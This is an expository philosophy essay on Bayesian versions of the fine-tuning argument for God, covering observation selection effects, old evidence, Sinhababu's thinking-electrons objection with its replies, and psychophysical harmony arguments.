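Sober's model is a story by the astronomer Arthur Eddington, which Schnall (2009) sets out in detail in *Anthropic Observation Selection Effects and the Design Argument*. A fisherman nets a large sample of fish, sees that every one is at least ten inches long, and concludes that the lake has no smaller fish. But his net can't hold anything shorter than ten inches, so he would have had the same sort of catch if the lake were full of minnows. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, meaning that the way someone gathers the data limits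 what the data could have been. Schnall adds the case of a woman who stayed up all night, didn't hear herself snore, and so denies that she snores.

The usual counterexample comes from the philosopher John Leslie. A prisoner, whom Schnall calls Jones, faces a squad of sharpshooters. They all fire several times, and Jones finds himself unhurt. It seems obvious that he should suspect a fake execution. Suppose that one execution in a thousand is fake, and that a squad trying to kill him would miss with every shot only one time in a billion. The odds of a fake start at 1 to 999, and his survival raises them to about a million to one. But Jones could not have observed that he was dead, so by Sober's reasoning the probability of his survival is 1 on either hypothesis, and the odds of a fake should stay at 1 to 999.

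Sober at first accepted this. He held that a bystander could argue that Jones's survival favoured a fake execution, but Jones couldn't. Jones could still argue that his survival made a fake more probable than it had been before. Schnall objects that whether evidence favours a hypothesis shouldn't depend on who is reasoning, and that Jones would only be repeating the bystander's argument. Schnall also argues that Jones can't keep the second argument without the first. By Bayes's theorem, his survival raises the probability of a fake only if survival is more probable given a fake than it is overall. If both probabilities are 1, his survival leaves the probability of a fake unchanged. Schnall reports that Sober later agreed that Jones may reason as the bystander does, but still tried to separate Jones's case from fine-tuning by attaching dates to the events. Schnall doesn't think the dates make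 the difference.

In *Firing squads and fine-tuning* (2005), Jonathan Weisberg blames a confusion about what to treat as background when calculating a likelihood. As Schnall explains the reply, Jones does not know beforehand that he will observe his own survival. If he did, he would have nothing to fear. He knows only that if he observes the outcome of the execution, he will observe that he survived, which doesn't imply that he will survive. Weisberg says the same about the constants. We are entitled to assume that if we observe whether the constants permit life, we will find that they do, but this doesn't imply that they do.

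Weisberg's conditional is a neutral fact, because it is certain to be true both if the execution is real and if it is fake. Jones can therefore add it to his background without changing the likelihood ratio of his survival, which stays at a billion. "I survived" is not neutral, because it is a billion times more probable on one hypothesis than on the other.

Schnall fairly objects that Weisberg, in this reply, seems to assume without argument that background has to be something we knew before the evidence came in. Long before anyone studied the constants, we knew that life exists, so if timing mattered, the fine-tuning argument would be weaker than Jones's. But the order of the evidence doesn't affect the final odds, so Jones can put his survival into the background at any point, as long as he counts the factor of a billion.

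Eddington's fisherman is in a different position because the size of his mesh is equally probable whatever lives in the lake. He can therefore count it as background without leaving out any evidence. Given the mesh, a catch of large fish is certain on both hypotheses, so the selection effect prevents the catch from favoring either one.

Schnall prefers to draw the distinction by causal explanation. The mesh explains why all the fish in the catch are long. Our existence implies that the constants suit life but doesn't explain why they do, just as a flagpole's shadow lets us work out its height but doesn't explain it. This criterion gives the right answer in each case, but Bayes's theorem has no term for explanation, and likelihood ratios give the same answers without one. To apply the distinction, Schnall suggests imagining ourselves at a time before the constants had their values and asking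 which hypothesis would then have made us more confident that they would suit life.

### The problem of old evidence

To follow that suggestion, we have to pretend not to know something we have always known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the difficulty that if probabilities are degrees of rational expectation, the probability that our universe permits life seems to be 1. If P(C) is 1, then P(C|T) and P(C|N) are also 1, and C can't be evidence for anything.

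As Monton points out, this reasoning would also rule out evidence that scientists accept. Astronomers had measured the slow turning of Mercury's orbit well before Einstein proposed general relativity, and physicists still counted it as support for the theory. How a fact we already accept can support a hypothesis is a general puzzle that philosophers call the problem of old evidence.

Monton also has an example in which the old evidence is life itself. God shows you a closed box containing a ball that is either black or white, and you give each colour a probability of 0.5. God then explains that a random number from 1 to 20 settled both the colour and whether the universe would permit life:

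| Number | Universe | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | lifeless | black |
| 10 | lifeless | white |
| 11 to 19 | life-permitting | white |
| 20 | life-permitting | black |

Since the universe permits life, the number was between 11 and 20, and nine of those ten numbers go with a white ball. Your credence in white should rise to 0.9, even though you already knew that the universe permits life and could never have observed otherwise. As with the two coins, you need both facts. God's explanation alone leaves your credence in white at 0.5, because ten of the twenty numbers go with a white ball, and without that explanation, the fact that the universe permits life is not evidence about the box.

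For fine-tuning, Monton adopts a standard response to the problem. We construct an earlier set of credences, which he calls ur-probabilities, by supposing that we don't fully believe the universe permits life. We then update these on the fact that it does. If a life-permitting universe is more probable if God exists than if God doesn't, the ur-probability that God exists rises. Monton thinks this makes the fine-tuning argument stronger than its defenders had realised, because it explains how P(C|N) can be small for people who know C is true.

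Monton then uses the same method against the argument. Most people's current credence in God depends on facts that imply life. Christians rely partly on accounts of Jesus, and others on the human eye or on consciousness. If we set life aside, we have to set this evidence aside too, which leaves only arguments that do not depend on life, such as the ontological argument, which tries to prove God's existence from the concept of God. For nearly everyone, then, the ur-probability of God should be much lower than their current credence.

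Suppose someone's odds on theism today are 1 to 9, and they have already given life its full weight of 1000. Their ur-odds are 1 to 9,000. Updating on life multiplies these by 1000 and brings them back to 1 to 9. Multiplying by 1000 again would count life twice. This is also the best defence for someone who uses Ikeda and Jefferys's theorem and says that their odds of 1 to 9 already take life into account. The defence is consistent, but it commits them to odds on theism of 1 to 9,000 before taking life into account.

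People may not have given life its full weight before physicists discovered the fine-tuning. Someone who assumed that half of all possible constants permit life would have raised their odds by a factor of only 2 because life exists. If their odds were then 1 to 9, their ur-odds were 1 to 18, and multiplying those by the correct factor of 1000 gives about 56 to 1. This assumes that the narrowness of the range is itself equally probable on both hypotheses. Monton agrees that the fine-tuning argument succeeds for people who set life aside in this way, keeping the form of our physical laws and forgetting only the constants.

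But we could forget in other ways. We could suppose that we know which particles exist but not the laws that govern them, or that we know how dense matter is in each region of space and time but not what it is made of. Either way, we would already have expected most possible universes to be lifeless, and a discovery about the constants in our particular laws would hardly change that expectation. Monton sees no rational requirement to forget in one way rather than another, and concludes that "it is reasonable to not be surprised" by the fine-tuning.

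In the scenarios that Monton uses against the argument, the fact that the universe permits life still raises the ur-probability of God. The news about the constants adds nothing further, because the person had already counted life as a lucky result on naturalism. So Monton gives people a reason not to change their minds when they read about fine-tuning, provided that they had already counted life properly.

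The restrictive laws are also old evidence, since people have long known that a blow to the head can interrupt thought. But if the equality premise is true, R does not cause the same trouble. Once someone has set aside life and whatever depends on it, forgetting R as well does not change their odds between theism and naturalism, so they don't have to work out how much weight they had already given R.

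## The objection that God could give minds to any kind of matter

If God made the universe, God chose the restrictive laws as well as the constants, and could have chosen different ones. Sinhababu bases an objection to the fine-tuning argument on this. The version he criticises has two premises. The first is that intelligent life exists and requires constants within very narrow ranges. The second is that if this is so, God probably set the constants. Sinhababu is willing to grant that such constants would be very improbable without God, but he denies that intelligent life requires them.

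### Hydrogen in love

A good God cares about minds capable of things like pleasure, knowledge, friendship and love, and none of these seems to require cells or carbon. If the strong force were too weak to hold together any element except hydrogen, God could combine that physics with permissive laws, under which protons and electrons feel the forces that act on them. Sinhababu imagines an electron and a proton that long for each other as their charges pull them closer, and that fall in love when they form an atom. He also imagines two electrons that tell each other their life stories whenever they are a prime number of centimetres apart, and a feeling of awe at the universe shared by any six particles that form a regular hexagon.

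The examples with prime numbers and hexagons show how an electron could have a rich mind even though it has no parts that could store a memory or process a sensation. Under these laws, its thoughts depend on its past and its distances from other particles, which can be arbitrarily complicated in a large universe. Sinhababu responds to the worry that the laws are strange by pointing out that fundamental laws in physics are normally about particles, so laws that apply only to things as large and intricate as brains would be more unusual.

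Robin Collins writes that God would want embodied, vulnerable creatures who can make moral choices. On Sinhababu's account, particles seem to qualify. They have bodies, antimatter can destroy them, and a proton might grieve when it loses its electron to another proton. If acting freely only means acting on one's own desires, a particle whose desires correspond to its charge can act freely. If it means making choices that nothing determines, nobody knows how either a brain or a particle would do that.

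The part about action is the least convincing. An electron's charge determines how it moves whether or not it is in love, so the laws would have to give it desires that fit the movements physics would produce anyway. That may be true of us too, but a person can do many more things than approach and retreat, so electrons would be much more limited as agents even if their feelings could be as rich as ours.

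Monton had already discussed an objection in which colliding hydrogen atoms give rise to mental states. A defender can answer that hydrogen never thinks under the actual laws. That answer doesn't work against Sinhababu's objection, because it supposes different laws, and an all-powerful God would not have been limited to R.

### Can a theist call permissive laws impossible?

The natural reply is that loving electrons are impossible, and that not even God can do the impossible. Philosophers call something metaphysically impossible if it could not have been so under any laws of nature. Many think water without hydrogen is metaphysically impossible, because to be water is to be made of hydrogen and oxygen in a certain way. Physicalists say much the same about the mind. If love just is a certain physical state, then nothing can love without being in that state, and electrons are far too simple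 to be in it.

Sinhababu argues that theists can't say love is a physical state, because they believe in a God who loves us without having a body. A theist could avoid this problem by giving God a body or by denying that God has mental states, but would then lose the other premise of the fine-tuning argument. A physical God would be subject to the constants and would come into existence too late to set them. A God without mental states wouldn't want living creatures or know how to create them. Sinhababu concludes that someone who accepts a bodiless God but rules out loving electrons is simply prejudiced.

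Cavedon-Taylor replies that theists can believe God has a mind without a body and still deny that any kind of matter could have a mind. Two people can make a valid contract without writing anything down, but it doesn't follow that a contract can be written on running water. Similarly, perhaps finite minds need the right kind of body even though an infinite mind needs none.

He is right about the logic. But he claims only that Sinhababu hasn't shown thinking electrons to be possible, not that they are impossible. Theists have given up physicalism, which was the best explanation of why simple matter couldn't think, so they need another. A reader who commented on bothsidesbrigade's post suggests that created minds, unlike God's, may have to be embodied. That wouldn't help, since an electron is a body. Sinhababu also notes that Swinburne, who sides with the theists, allows that creatures he calls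 "particle-bodies" could perceive things.

For the Bayesian version of the argument, however, theists only need to take seriously the idea that permissive laws are impossible. Suppose that someone, on the assumption that God exists, has a credence of 0.1 that matter can't have a mind unless it is complex. If matter does have to be complex to have a mind, any laws that give minds to matter are restrictive, whatever God would have preferred. P(R|T) is then at least about 0.1. Since P(R|N) can't be more than 1, the middle factor in the three-factor rule can't be much less than 1/10. A fairly small doubt about whether electrons could think therefore prevents the objection from weakening the argument by more than a factor of about ten. The doubt can't rest on physicalism, since it has to be reasonable even on the assumption that God exists.

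### The fly on the wall

A defender can also grant that permissive laws are possible but hold our laws fixed. Sinhababu expects this reply and illustrates it with a story by John Leslie. In the version Leslie gives in *Anthropic Prediction*, a bullet hits a fly surrounded by empty wall. We would suspect that a marksman fired the bullet or that many bullets are hitting the wall. The shot would be no less suspicious if flies covered the rest of the wall so densely that a stray bullet there could hardly miss.

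The empty area in Leslie's story represents possible universes with the same fundamental physics as ours but different force strengths and particle masses. Sinhababu takes it to represent universes with our psychophysical laws. Each fly is a universe with intelligent life, and the distant parts of the wall, thick with flies, are the universes with permissive laws. This gives what he calls the restricted fine-tuning argument:

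1. For intelligent life to exist under the actual psychophysical laws, as it does, the constants must lie within very narrow ranges.
2. If so, God more probably set the constants than not.
3. So God probably exists.

Since thinking electrons in other possible universes are no longer a counterexample to the first premise, Sinhababu turns to the second. God's power and goodness make minds likely, but Sinhababu sees no reason why they should make minds under restrictive laws likely. An all-powerful God could have chosen other laws. Sinhababu also observes that moral philosophers have called many things good, but never laws that make it hard to have a mind. We have no reason to think that God shares marksmen's liking for isolated targets.

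Suppose the wall has a million squares. A thousand of them form a patch that is empty except for one fly, and each of the other 999,000 squares has a fly. A stray bullet is equally likely to hit any square. The marksmen never miss, but they choose their targets differently.

| Who fired | Chance that the shot lands in the clear patch | Chance of hitting the fly, given that it does | Chance of hitting this fly | Compared with a stray bullet |
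|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular (a stray bullet) | 1/1000 | 1/1000 | 1/1,000,000 | 1 |
| A marksman who picks the isolated fly half the time | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 500,000 |
| A marksman who picks a square at random and shoots the nearest fly in that part of the wall | 1/1000 | 1 | 1/1000 | 1000 |
| A marksman who picks any fly at random | 1/999,001 | 1 | 1/999,001 | about 1 |

The clear patch corresponds to R, and the fly in it to C. Sinhababu's answer to the restricted argument concerns only P(R|T), the chance that the shot lands in the clear patch. If the laws are restrictive, a God who wants minds still has just as much reason to choose constants that allow brains. Sinhababu gives no reason to lower P(C|T,R), and P(C|N,R) doesn't depend on God.

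Sinhababu makes two claims about P(R|T). The first is that God has no reason to favour restrictive laws, which by itself does not weaken the restricted argument. The marksman who picks a square at random has no preference for the clear patch, yet the dead fly still favours the hypothesis that he fired over that of a stray bullet by a factor of 1000. The argument requires only that restrictive laws be roughly as probable if God exists as they are if naturalism is true. Sinhababu writes as if it required a God who would create intelligent life only under laws like ours.

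The other claim is that God would be much more likely to choose permissive laws, because universes with them are much more likely to contain intelligent life. If this is right, P(R|T) is lower than P(R|N), and the evidence from the constants weakens or disappears. But his reason is poor. Permissive laws make minds more likely if the constants are left to chance, but a God who also sets the constants can ensure minds under either sort of law.

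The result would be different if God chose like the marksman in the last row, who nearly always shoots elsewhere because nearly all the flies are elsewhere. For that marksman the two factors cancel, and the fly is no evidence that anybody aimed. So the objection could still succeed, but it needs an account of how a designer would choose among possible laws, and it isn't enough to say that a designer would have no motive for choosing restrictive ones.

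There is a sign of this in one of Sinhababu's notes, where he says he won't consider versions of the argument on which the constants merely raise the probability that God exists. He admits that such versions might avoid his objection. Barnes's argument is one of them. Sinhababu's reason for leaving them out is that an atheist can accept a rise from one extremely low probability to another. That is true, but a large enough likelihood ratio can make a very low probability high.

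### Lonely electrons

Cavedon-Taylor has another reply, for theists who accept that permissive laws are possible. He first strengthens the objection by asking why a perfectly good God who cares about minds would make them so difficult to produce. In this form the objection resembles the problem of evil, and it would count against God's existence even if nobody had proposed the fine-tuning argument. But theists usually respond to such problems by looking for some way in which the apparent defect is for the best.

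He suggests that thinking electrons would be lonely. Most atoms are hydrogen, and a hydrogen atom has only one electron. If electrons had our capacity for love and friendship, vast numbers of them would have hardly any companions and a very limited view of the universe. Such a world would contain far more minds than ours does, but a good God presumably cares about the quality of their lives as well as their number.

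That last point is fair, but the example is a poor one. A hydrogen atom also contains a proton, and in Sinhababu's story the electron falls in love with it. His electrons can also talk to each other across empty space. If they are lonely, God can help them by adjusting the psychophysical laws, without moving any matter. Cavedon-Taylor considers only one solution, packing matter more densely. He answers that this would mean changing the constants, and that whoever proposes it has already conceded that the constants aren't fine-tuned, which makes Sinhababu's objection superfluous. But saying that God might have picked different constants to give electrons company doesn't concede that the constants aren't fine-tuned, because it would still be true that only a tiny range of constants allows complex bodies.

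Cavedon-Taylor also describes a world whose laws are only slightly more permissive than ours, where networks of water pipes or electrical circuits are conscious if they work in the same way as a brain. He worries that many of these minds would be like patients with locked-in syndrome, who are awake but can't move or speak. Perhaps God would avoid such laws for that reason, but even under them God would have a reason to choose life-permitting constants, because minds would still need complex structures. A network of pipes that works like a brain has to be about as complex as a brain, and a universe of hydrogen gas couldn't contain one.

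A referee of his paper had a better idea, that complex bodies make us more vulnerable to one another. Swinburne and Collins both argue that God permits suffering because this kind of vulnerability lets people protect, depend on and forgive each other in ways they otherwise couldn't. bothsidesbrigade doubts that any important good could require a body, because theists believe that God has none and yet has every perfection. This inference is hasty, because courage is good in a person even though a being that nothing can harm has no opportunity to be brave.

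The blogger adds that even if bodies do matter, God could sustain them by miracle whatever the constants were. Ikeda and Jefferys's theorem relies on this possibility, which applies even if we hold the restrictive laws fixed. It lowers P(C|T,R), but not by much unless God would nearly always prefer the miracle.

None of this shows whether a good God would prefer thinking animals to thinking particles. Cavedon-Taylor says he only needs to raise a doubt, and doesn't claim to have shown that our laws are the best possible.

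### How sure the critic has to be

A doubt may well be enough, because life-permitting constants are so improbable without a designer that a critic would have to show that God was tremendously more likely to create one of the other worlds than to create ours. Cavedon-Taylor reports this point in a footnote and credits it to a referee. The footnote refers to the minuscule probability that our world wasn't designed, but this confuses P(N|C) with P(C|N), the probability of such constants if nobody designed them. P(C|N) is the minuscule probability, and with that correction, the point follows from the three-factor rule.

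If P(C|N,R) is one part in 10<sup>136</sup>, which is Barnes's figure, and P(C|T,R) is only one in a million, then given R the constants favour theism by a factor of 10<sup>130</sup>. A critic might be 99.9 percent sure that God would choose permissive laws, and give restrictive laws an even chance on naturalism. The middle factor would then be 0.001/0.5, or 1/500. Even this strong opinion about what God would do leaves the total above 10<sup>127</sup>. To bring the total down to 1, the critic would have to put P(R|T) at about one in 10<sup>130</sup>.

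This is the best reply in Cavedon-Taylor's paper, but its strength depends on the tiny number it starts from. If life-permitting constants had a probability of 1/1000 on naturalism and were certain on theism, the same critic would reduce their effect to a factor of 2.

A critic can also get very small values of P(R|T) without attributing any strong preference to God. A marksman who picks a fly at random almost never hits one in the clear patch, even though he doesn't dislike the patch. The scarcer the flies are there, the less likely he is to hit one, and the same is true of the stray bullet. A critic who relied on this would have to be almost certain that God chooses in the same way as the marksman.

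### Laws that have to match

In a note, Sinhababu describes a new version of the fine-tuning argument, which a referee suggested to him. Psychophysical laws produce minds only if they apply to something that the physical laws allow. If they give minds only to charged particles, for example, and the physical laws don't allow charge, there will be no minds. If a random pair of physical and psychophysical laws would hardly ever fit together in this way, God could explain why ours do.

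Suppose there are a thousand possible kinds of structure, and the physical laws of any universe allow ten of them. If the psychophysical laws give minds to just one kind, chosen at random, the probability that it is one of the ten is 1/100. A God who wants minds would make sure that the physical and psychophysical laws match, so a match would favour theism by a factor of 100. But if the psychophysical laws give minds to a random half of the thousand kinds, the ten will include at least one of those kinds about 99.9 percent of the time, and a match is hardly any evidence for God.

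Sinhababu himself objects that the laws might be broad in this way. They might give a mind to anything that moves, or many narrow laws might together cover many kinds of particle. He still thinks this may be the most promising direction for the fine-tuning argument.

Leslie's wall shows the appeal of the new argument. The defender now counts the flies on the whole wall, not just those in the clear patch. Suppose there are only a thousand, scattered over the million squares. A marksman who would be happy with any fly hits this particular one with a probability of 1/1000, and a stray bullet hits it with a probability of one in a million. Hitting this fly now favours the marksman over the stray bullet by a factor of 1000, although he has no interest in isolated targets. Similarly, a defender of the new argument doesn't have to explain why God would choose restrictive laws, because it is enough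 that God wants minds of some sort.

Other philosophers have since asked why the laws should match. In *The Problem of Psychonomic Harmony*, Schmid asks why the psychophysical laws fit the states of the universe so that there is any conscious experience, and finds that several candidate solutions face new difficulties. *Psychophysical Harmony* argues for theism from a different match, between experiences and behaviour. For instance, pain goes with avoidance, which is a fitting response to it, but we can imagine laws under which it didn't.

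The new argument requires an estimate across all possible psychophysical laws, and nobody knows what share of them are broad. Physicists can work out what happens to nuclei when the strong force changes, but they have no equations for psychophysical laws. If we give broad laws even half of our credence on naturalism, and broad laws nearly always mesh, the match can favour theism by a factor of at most about 2. A defender may answer that our actual laws are narrow, as they certainly seem to be, but this uses R as evidence again, so the defender has to say how probable R is if God exists.

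## Whether theism and naturalism make these laws equally probable

The usual case for the equality premise is that theism and naturalism are claims about whether there is a God, not about which kinds of matter have minds. So someone could list the possible psychophysical laws and spread their credence over them in the same way under either hypothesis. Restrictive laws would then be equally probable on both.

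An example from *Psychophysical Harmony*, by the philosophers Cutter and Crummett, makes this more persuasive. The exact arrangement of the stars is extremely improbable if there is no God, but it is just as improbable if there is one, so it isn't evidence either way. Stars that spelled out "I am the Alpha and the Omega" would be evidence for God, because God might have a reason to arrange them like that. Similarly, a set of laws of nature, however odd or complicated, is no more probable on theism than on naturalism unless there is something valuable about it. If restrictive laws are no better and no worse than the alternatives, the equality premise is true.

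That condition is doubtful, because God is supposed to care about minds, and it would be surprising if God had no preference about the laws that determine who has one. God's reasons for and against restrictive laws would have to balance, as far as we can tell. The argument also assumes that believing in God makes no difference to what one should think a mind is, but theists believe in at least one mind without a body.

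### Laws that could not have been different

Many physicalists identify mental states with physical states, which would make the psychophysical laws necessary truths. A necessary truth could not have been false, so the restrictive laws might seem to have a likelihood of 1 on both theism and naturalism.

This doesn't follow, because a likelihood here is a degree of belief. The millionth digit of pi could not have been different, but someone who has never looked it up should give each of the ten digits a credence of 0.1. Page (2020) likewise argues in *Arguing to Theism from Consciousness* that calling panpsychism a necessary truth doesn't make it certain in advance, since credences "need not track metaphysical necessities". Cutter and Crummett imagine ancient astronomers who wonder whether the evening star is the same object as one of the other bodies they know. Any such identity would be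 necessary, but the astronomers still have to divide their credence among the candidates. Similarly, if physicalism is true, pain is some physical state, and we have to find out which.

If the laws are necessary, that helps the equality premise. Not even God can change a necessary truth, so God's preferences about the laws wouldn't matter, and we would have no obvious reason to expect different laws on theism than on naturalism.

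We can write this as a sum. Let *q* be the credence that the laws are necessary, *a* the credence that they are restrictive if they are necessary, and *b* the credence that they are restrictive if they could have been different. The likelihood of R on either hypothesis is then

*q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

The value of *a* should be about the same on theism as on naturalism, but *q* and *b* may differ.

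A naturalist has good reasons to be a physicalist, and most physicalist theories rule out electrons with rich minds. Functionalists, for example, hold that a mental state is whatever state does a certain job, such as storing information or making a creature avoid damage, and an electron has no parts that could do such jobs. So a physicalist naturalist can put P(R|N) near 1. The physicalist's account of minds justifies this value, since we couldn't infer that the laws are restrictive merely from their being necessary.

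A theist can still be a physicalist about created minds, and Page mentions two Christian philosophers, Peter van Inwagen and Hud Hudson, who are materialists about creatures but not about God. But someone who already accepts one non-physical mind has less reason to insist that all others are physical, so *q* should usually be lower on theism.

Suppose *q* is 0.9 on naturalism and 0.3 on theism, while *a* is 0.99 and *b* is 0.2 on both. Then P(R|N) is about 0.91 and P(R|T) is about 0.44, so R favors naturalism by a factor of only a little more than two, even though the two views disagree greatly about what minds are. For the factor to reach ten, P(R|T) would have to be about 0.09. Since necessary laws are almost certainly restrictive in this example, *q* could then be no more than about 0.09 on theism, even if God would never choose restrictive laws.

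Restrictive laws are unsurprising to a physicalist, but they are surprising to a naturalist who is a dualist and thinks that the psychophysical laws could have been different. Sinhababu points out that fundamental laws are normally about particles, and Cutter and Crummett recall J. J. C. Smart's complaint that laws linking experiences to whole patterns of neurons have an odd "smell", unlike anything else in science. On this view, *b* is low. P(R|N) is an average over both kinds of naturalism, so its value depends mostly on how probable physicalism is if there is no God.

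### Minds that depend on brains

Paul Draper, a philosopher of religion, thinks the dependence of minds on brains is strong evidence against theism. Vandergriff (2017) summarises his argument in *Naturalism, theism, and multiply realizable mental states*. Theism implies an extreme dualism, because it makes a wholly non-physical mind the source of everything physical. If theism were true, we should expect minds in general to be fundamentally non-physical. But a stroke can take away someone's memory or change their character, as a naturalist would expect.

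Sinhababu thinks God would probably have let simple matter think, while Draper thinks God would probably have made minds that don't depend on matter at all. On either view, it is surprising that minds need brains if God exists, and P(R|T) is lower than P(R|N).

Vandergriff replies that Draper assumes God's mind is a mind because of the immaterial stuff it is made of. If functionalism is true, something is a mind because of what it does, whatever it is made of. God's mind and ours could then be minds in exactly the same sense, even though only ours have physical parts. We therefore can't infer from God's nature that our minds should be immaterial too.

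This answers the inference, but it doesn't make the two likelihoods equal. If minds can be made of anything that does the right job, God could have made ours out of immaterial stuff, while naturalism allows only physical stuff. Dependence on brains is therefore one of several possibilities under theism and nearly the only one under naturalism. So it still favours naturalism, though by much less than it would if theism led us to expect souls that don't need brains.

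Draper (2008), in *Collins' Case for Cosmic Design*, also describes a general mistake that makes such facts easy to miss, which he calls the fallacy of understated evidence. Someone commits it by using a general fact to support a hypothesis while leaving out a more specific fact they know about the same subject that does not support it. His example is a prosecutor who points out that the defendant bought a knife a few days before the stabbing but does not mention that it was a butter knife.

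Suppose the defendant had a 20 percent chance of buying a knife that week if guilty and a 5 percent chance if innocent. The fact that the defendant bought a knife then favours guilt by a factor of 4. But suppose it was a butter knife, which only 1 percent of guilty buyers would choose, compared with 40 percent of innocent buyers. The probability of buying a butter knife is then 0.2 percent if the defendant is guilty and 2 percent if innocent, so buying one favours innocence by a factor of 10.

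Draper is responding to Robin Collins's version of the fine-tuning argument. Collins's evidence is that intelligent life exists, but we know something more specific: the only intelligent life we have found is human. An all-powerful God could have made far more impressive beings. Humans are "a hair's breadth away from monkeys" by that standard, and they are also selfish by nature and badly informed about morality and religion. Draper argues that, given that some intelligent life exists, it is many times more probable that we would find only humans if there is no God and only one universe. He adds that even if nobody can prove this, it is enough for his purposes that nobody can disprove it.

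The critic needs to do more than that last step requires, because an unrefuted suggestion that the ratio is very small doesn't show that it is. The suggestion gives us a reason to spread our credence over several values, and we then use the average likelihood in the Bayesian calculation. But the general lesson is sound, and it applies to minds as well as to life. Even if the existence of minds favours theism, the further fact that they need brains may remove some or all of that support.

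### What complex bodies are good for

Collins's reply, *Clarifying the Case for Cosmic Design* (2008), which Internet Infidels published alongside Draper's essay, requires only that finite, vulnerable moral agents add something good to reality. Collins doesn't claim that humans are the best beings God could make, and he thinks God has probably made other creatures and other universes as well.

Collins then connects vulnerability to brains by quoting Swinburne, who describes the body as "a public place" where intentions become actions and stimuli become sensations and beliefs. Because these processes happen in a physical object, other people can damage or improve them. For example, a teacher can change how a child thinks, and a drunk driver can ruin someone's memory. Swinburne concludes that creatures need bodies to have limited freedom and responsibility for each other.

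This is a better reason for restrictive laws than vulnerability alone. Antimatter could destroy Sinhababu's electrons, so they are vulnerable in one way, but they have no inner workings that a neighbour could repair or educate. A person can be responsible for another's mind, in Swinburne's sense, only if that mind depends on something complicated.

Even so, on this argument God has a reason to make laws on which brains have minds, but according to R, *only* complex structures have them. God could have had all of Swinburne's goods in a universe where hydrogen atoms have minds too. So a theist also needs a reason for God to keep simple matter unconscious. One possible reason is that if every particle could suffer, lighting a fire might cause immense suffering. Another is Cutter and Crummett's suggestion that if experience responded directly to the particles in our brains, the result would be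 "a chaotic and disharmonious mess". But a God who chooses the laws could presumably make conscious particles that don't suffer, and could also give people coherent experiences of their own.

Collins admits that his reply also has a drawback. He had always assumed that he could treat the problem of evil separately from fine-tuning, but Draper's objection convinced him otherwise, because the kind of body that lets people help each other almost certainly brings suffering too. He says that without some justification of that suffering, it isn't clear that a universe with such creatures is better than none. He still thinks that fine-tuning and evil together favour theism, because we can be more confident that such a universe is improbable on naturalism than that it is improbable on theism. But that confidence comes from the physics of the constants, and nobody has a comparable calculation for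 the psychophysical laws, so it doesn't help determine the ratio for R.

The suggestion that God made many kinds of universe also faces another problem. It raises the probability that restrictive laws hold somewhere, but R is about the laws here. Cutter and Crummett make this point against naturalists who appeal to many universes. A large enough collection will contain every sort of marvel, but that doesn't make it likely that *we* would observe one. If God has made many universes and most minds are in permissive ones, it is still surprising that we are in a restrictive one.

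### Consciousness as evidence for God

So far the comparison has been between restrictive and permissive laws, but on naturalism there might also have been no consciousness at all. Page argues that the existence of consciousness favours theism.

His simplest version starts with even odds. Consciousness has a probability of 0.75 on theism, because God might want to share life or knowledge with others but might also have created nothing. On naturalism its probability is 0.5. Learning that consciousness exists raises the credence in theism from 0.5 to 0.6. Page thinks this version is hard to assess, because consciousness might arise easily in many godless universes, including those with permissive laws.

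Page therefore offers a stronger version that holds our laws of nature fixed, which rules out both the possibility that God created nothing and the universes where minds are easy to produce. He holds the physical laws fixed and asks whether there would be minds. Defenders of fine-tuning make a similar move with R, but they hold the laws about minds fixed and ask whether the physics would suit them. Page explains in a note that his fixed laws have to exclude the psychophysical ones, because otherwise they might already guarantee that evolved brains are conscious, and consciousness would be no evidence for God.

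Page also needs an equality premise. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that our physical laws do not change the odds between theism and naturalism. He defends this only by noting that fine-tuning would raise the odds of theism and the suffering these laws cause would lower them, and he invites readers who disagree to use their own numbers.

To show that consciousness is improbable on naturalism, Page uses an argument he credits to the philosopher Alex Pruss. Most of us would have no moral qualms about generating 100 billion random computer programs and running them on an isolated machine. If more than about one simple program in 100 billion were conscious, we should worry that one might be in agony. Evolution has produced about five billion species. If their brains are like random programs in this respect, the chance that even one species is conscious is at most about 5 percent.

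The weak point is the comparison with random programs. Natural selection favours creatures that remember, notice damage and act to avoid it, and functionalists think minds consist of states with those roles. Page answers that we can't determine in advance from functionalism which computations are conscious. That is right about functionalism in general, but hardly any functionalist would give a random program the same chance of being conscious as a brain that learns from injury.

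Page's argument bears on the equality premise because R includes the claim that brains have minds. If many naturalistic universes have no minds at all, P(R|N) is lower than it looks when we compare only restrictive and permissive laws. But Page also thinks panpsychism is more probable on theism, since a God who values consciousness might want as much of it as possible. Panpsychism doesn't by itself contradict R, because conscious particles needn't have rich minds. Page's reasoning still gives the critic some help, since a God who wanted as much consciousness as possible would seem more likely to choose permissive laws than restrictive ones.

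### Why pain goes with avoidance

Cutter and Crummett's own argument concerns which experiences go with which physical states. When something injures you, your brain goes into a state that makes you pull away and avoid the same thing in future. Evolution explains why you have a state that does this. The psychophysical laws link that state to pain, a bad experience that you have reason to avoid. They could conceivably have linked it to pleasure, so that people avoided what felt wonderful and gladly caused agony to those they loved. They could also have linked it to a neutral experience, like hearing a buzzing noise.

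Evolution can't explain why the laws are not like that, because it works with whatever laws there are. Creatures that pull away from fire survive equally well whatever they feel while doing it. Even if pain itself causes the avoidance, the laws could have given that causal role to pleasure. Most conceivable laws would produce some kind of mismatch, and so would the simplest ones, such as a law that gives every physical state the same buzzing experience. But God would have a reason to want a match, because without one nobody could act sensibly on what they feel. So the match is much more probable on theism. If it is 50 times more probable, which Cutter and Crummett call a very conservative estimate, someone who thought theism a tenth as probable as naturalism should now think it five times as probable as naturalism.

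They find a similar fit between experiences and what people say about them. If a machine that prints words and makes sounds always crunches before it prints "HIGH", a single mechanism inside it could explain the connection. If it always makes a high-pitched noise before "HIGH" and a loud one before "LOUD", a common mechanism isn't enough, because the fit between the sounds and the words also has to be explained. Similarly, we say that red looks more like orange than like green, and our experiences of the colours are related in that way.

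The main objection is that pain may be identical to the state that makes us avoid things. If so, neither could have occurred without the other, and there is no coincidence to explain. Cutter and Crummett reply that functionalism is only the view that pain is *some* functional state. Before looking at the evidence, we would have to divide our credence among many candidate states, most of which don't make us avoid things. A functionalist can build the right state into the theory, but the theory then has a much lower prior. They add that God can't choose the match between pain and avoidance if functionalism is true either, so theism makes the match more probable only through the possibility that functionalism is false, in which case God does choose.

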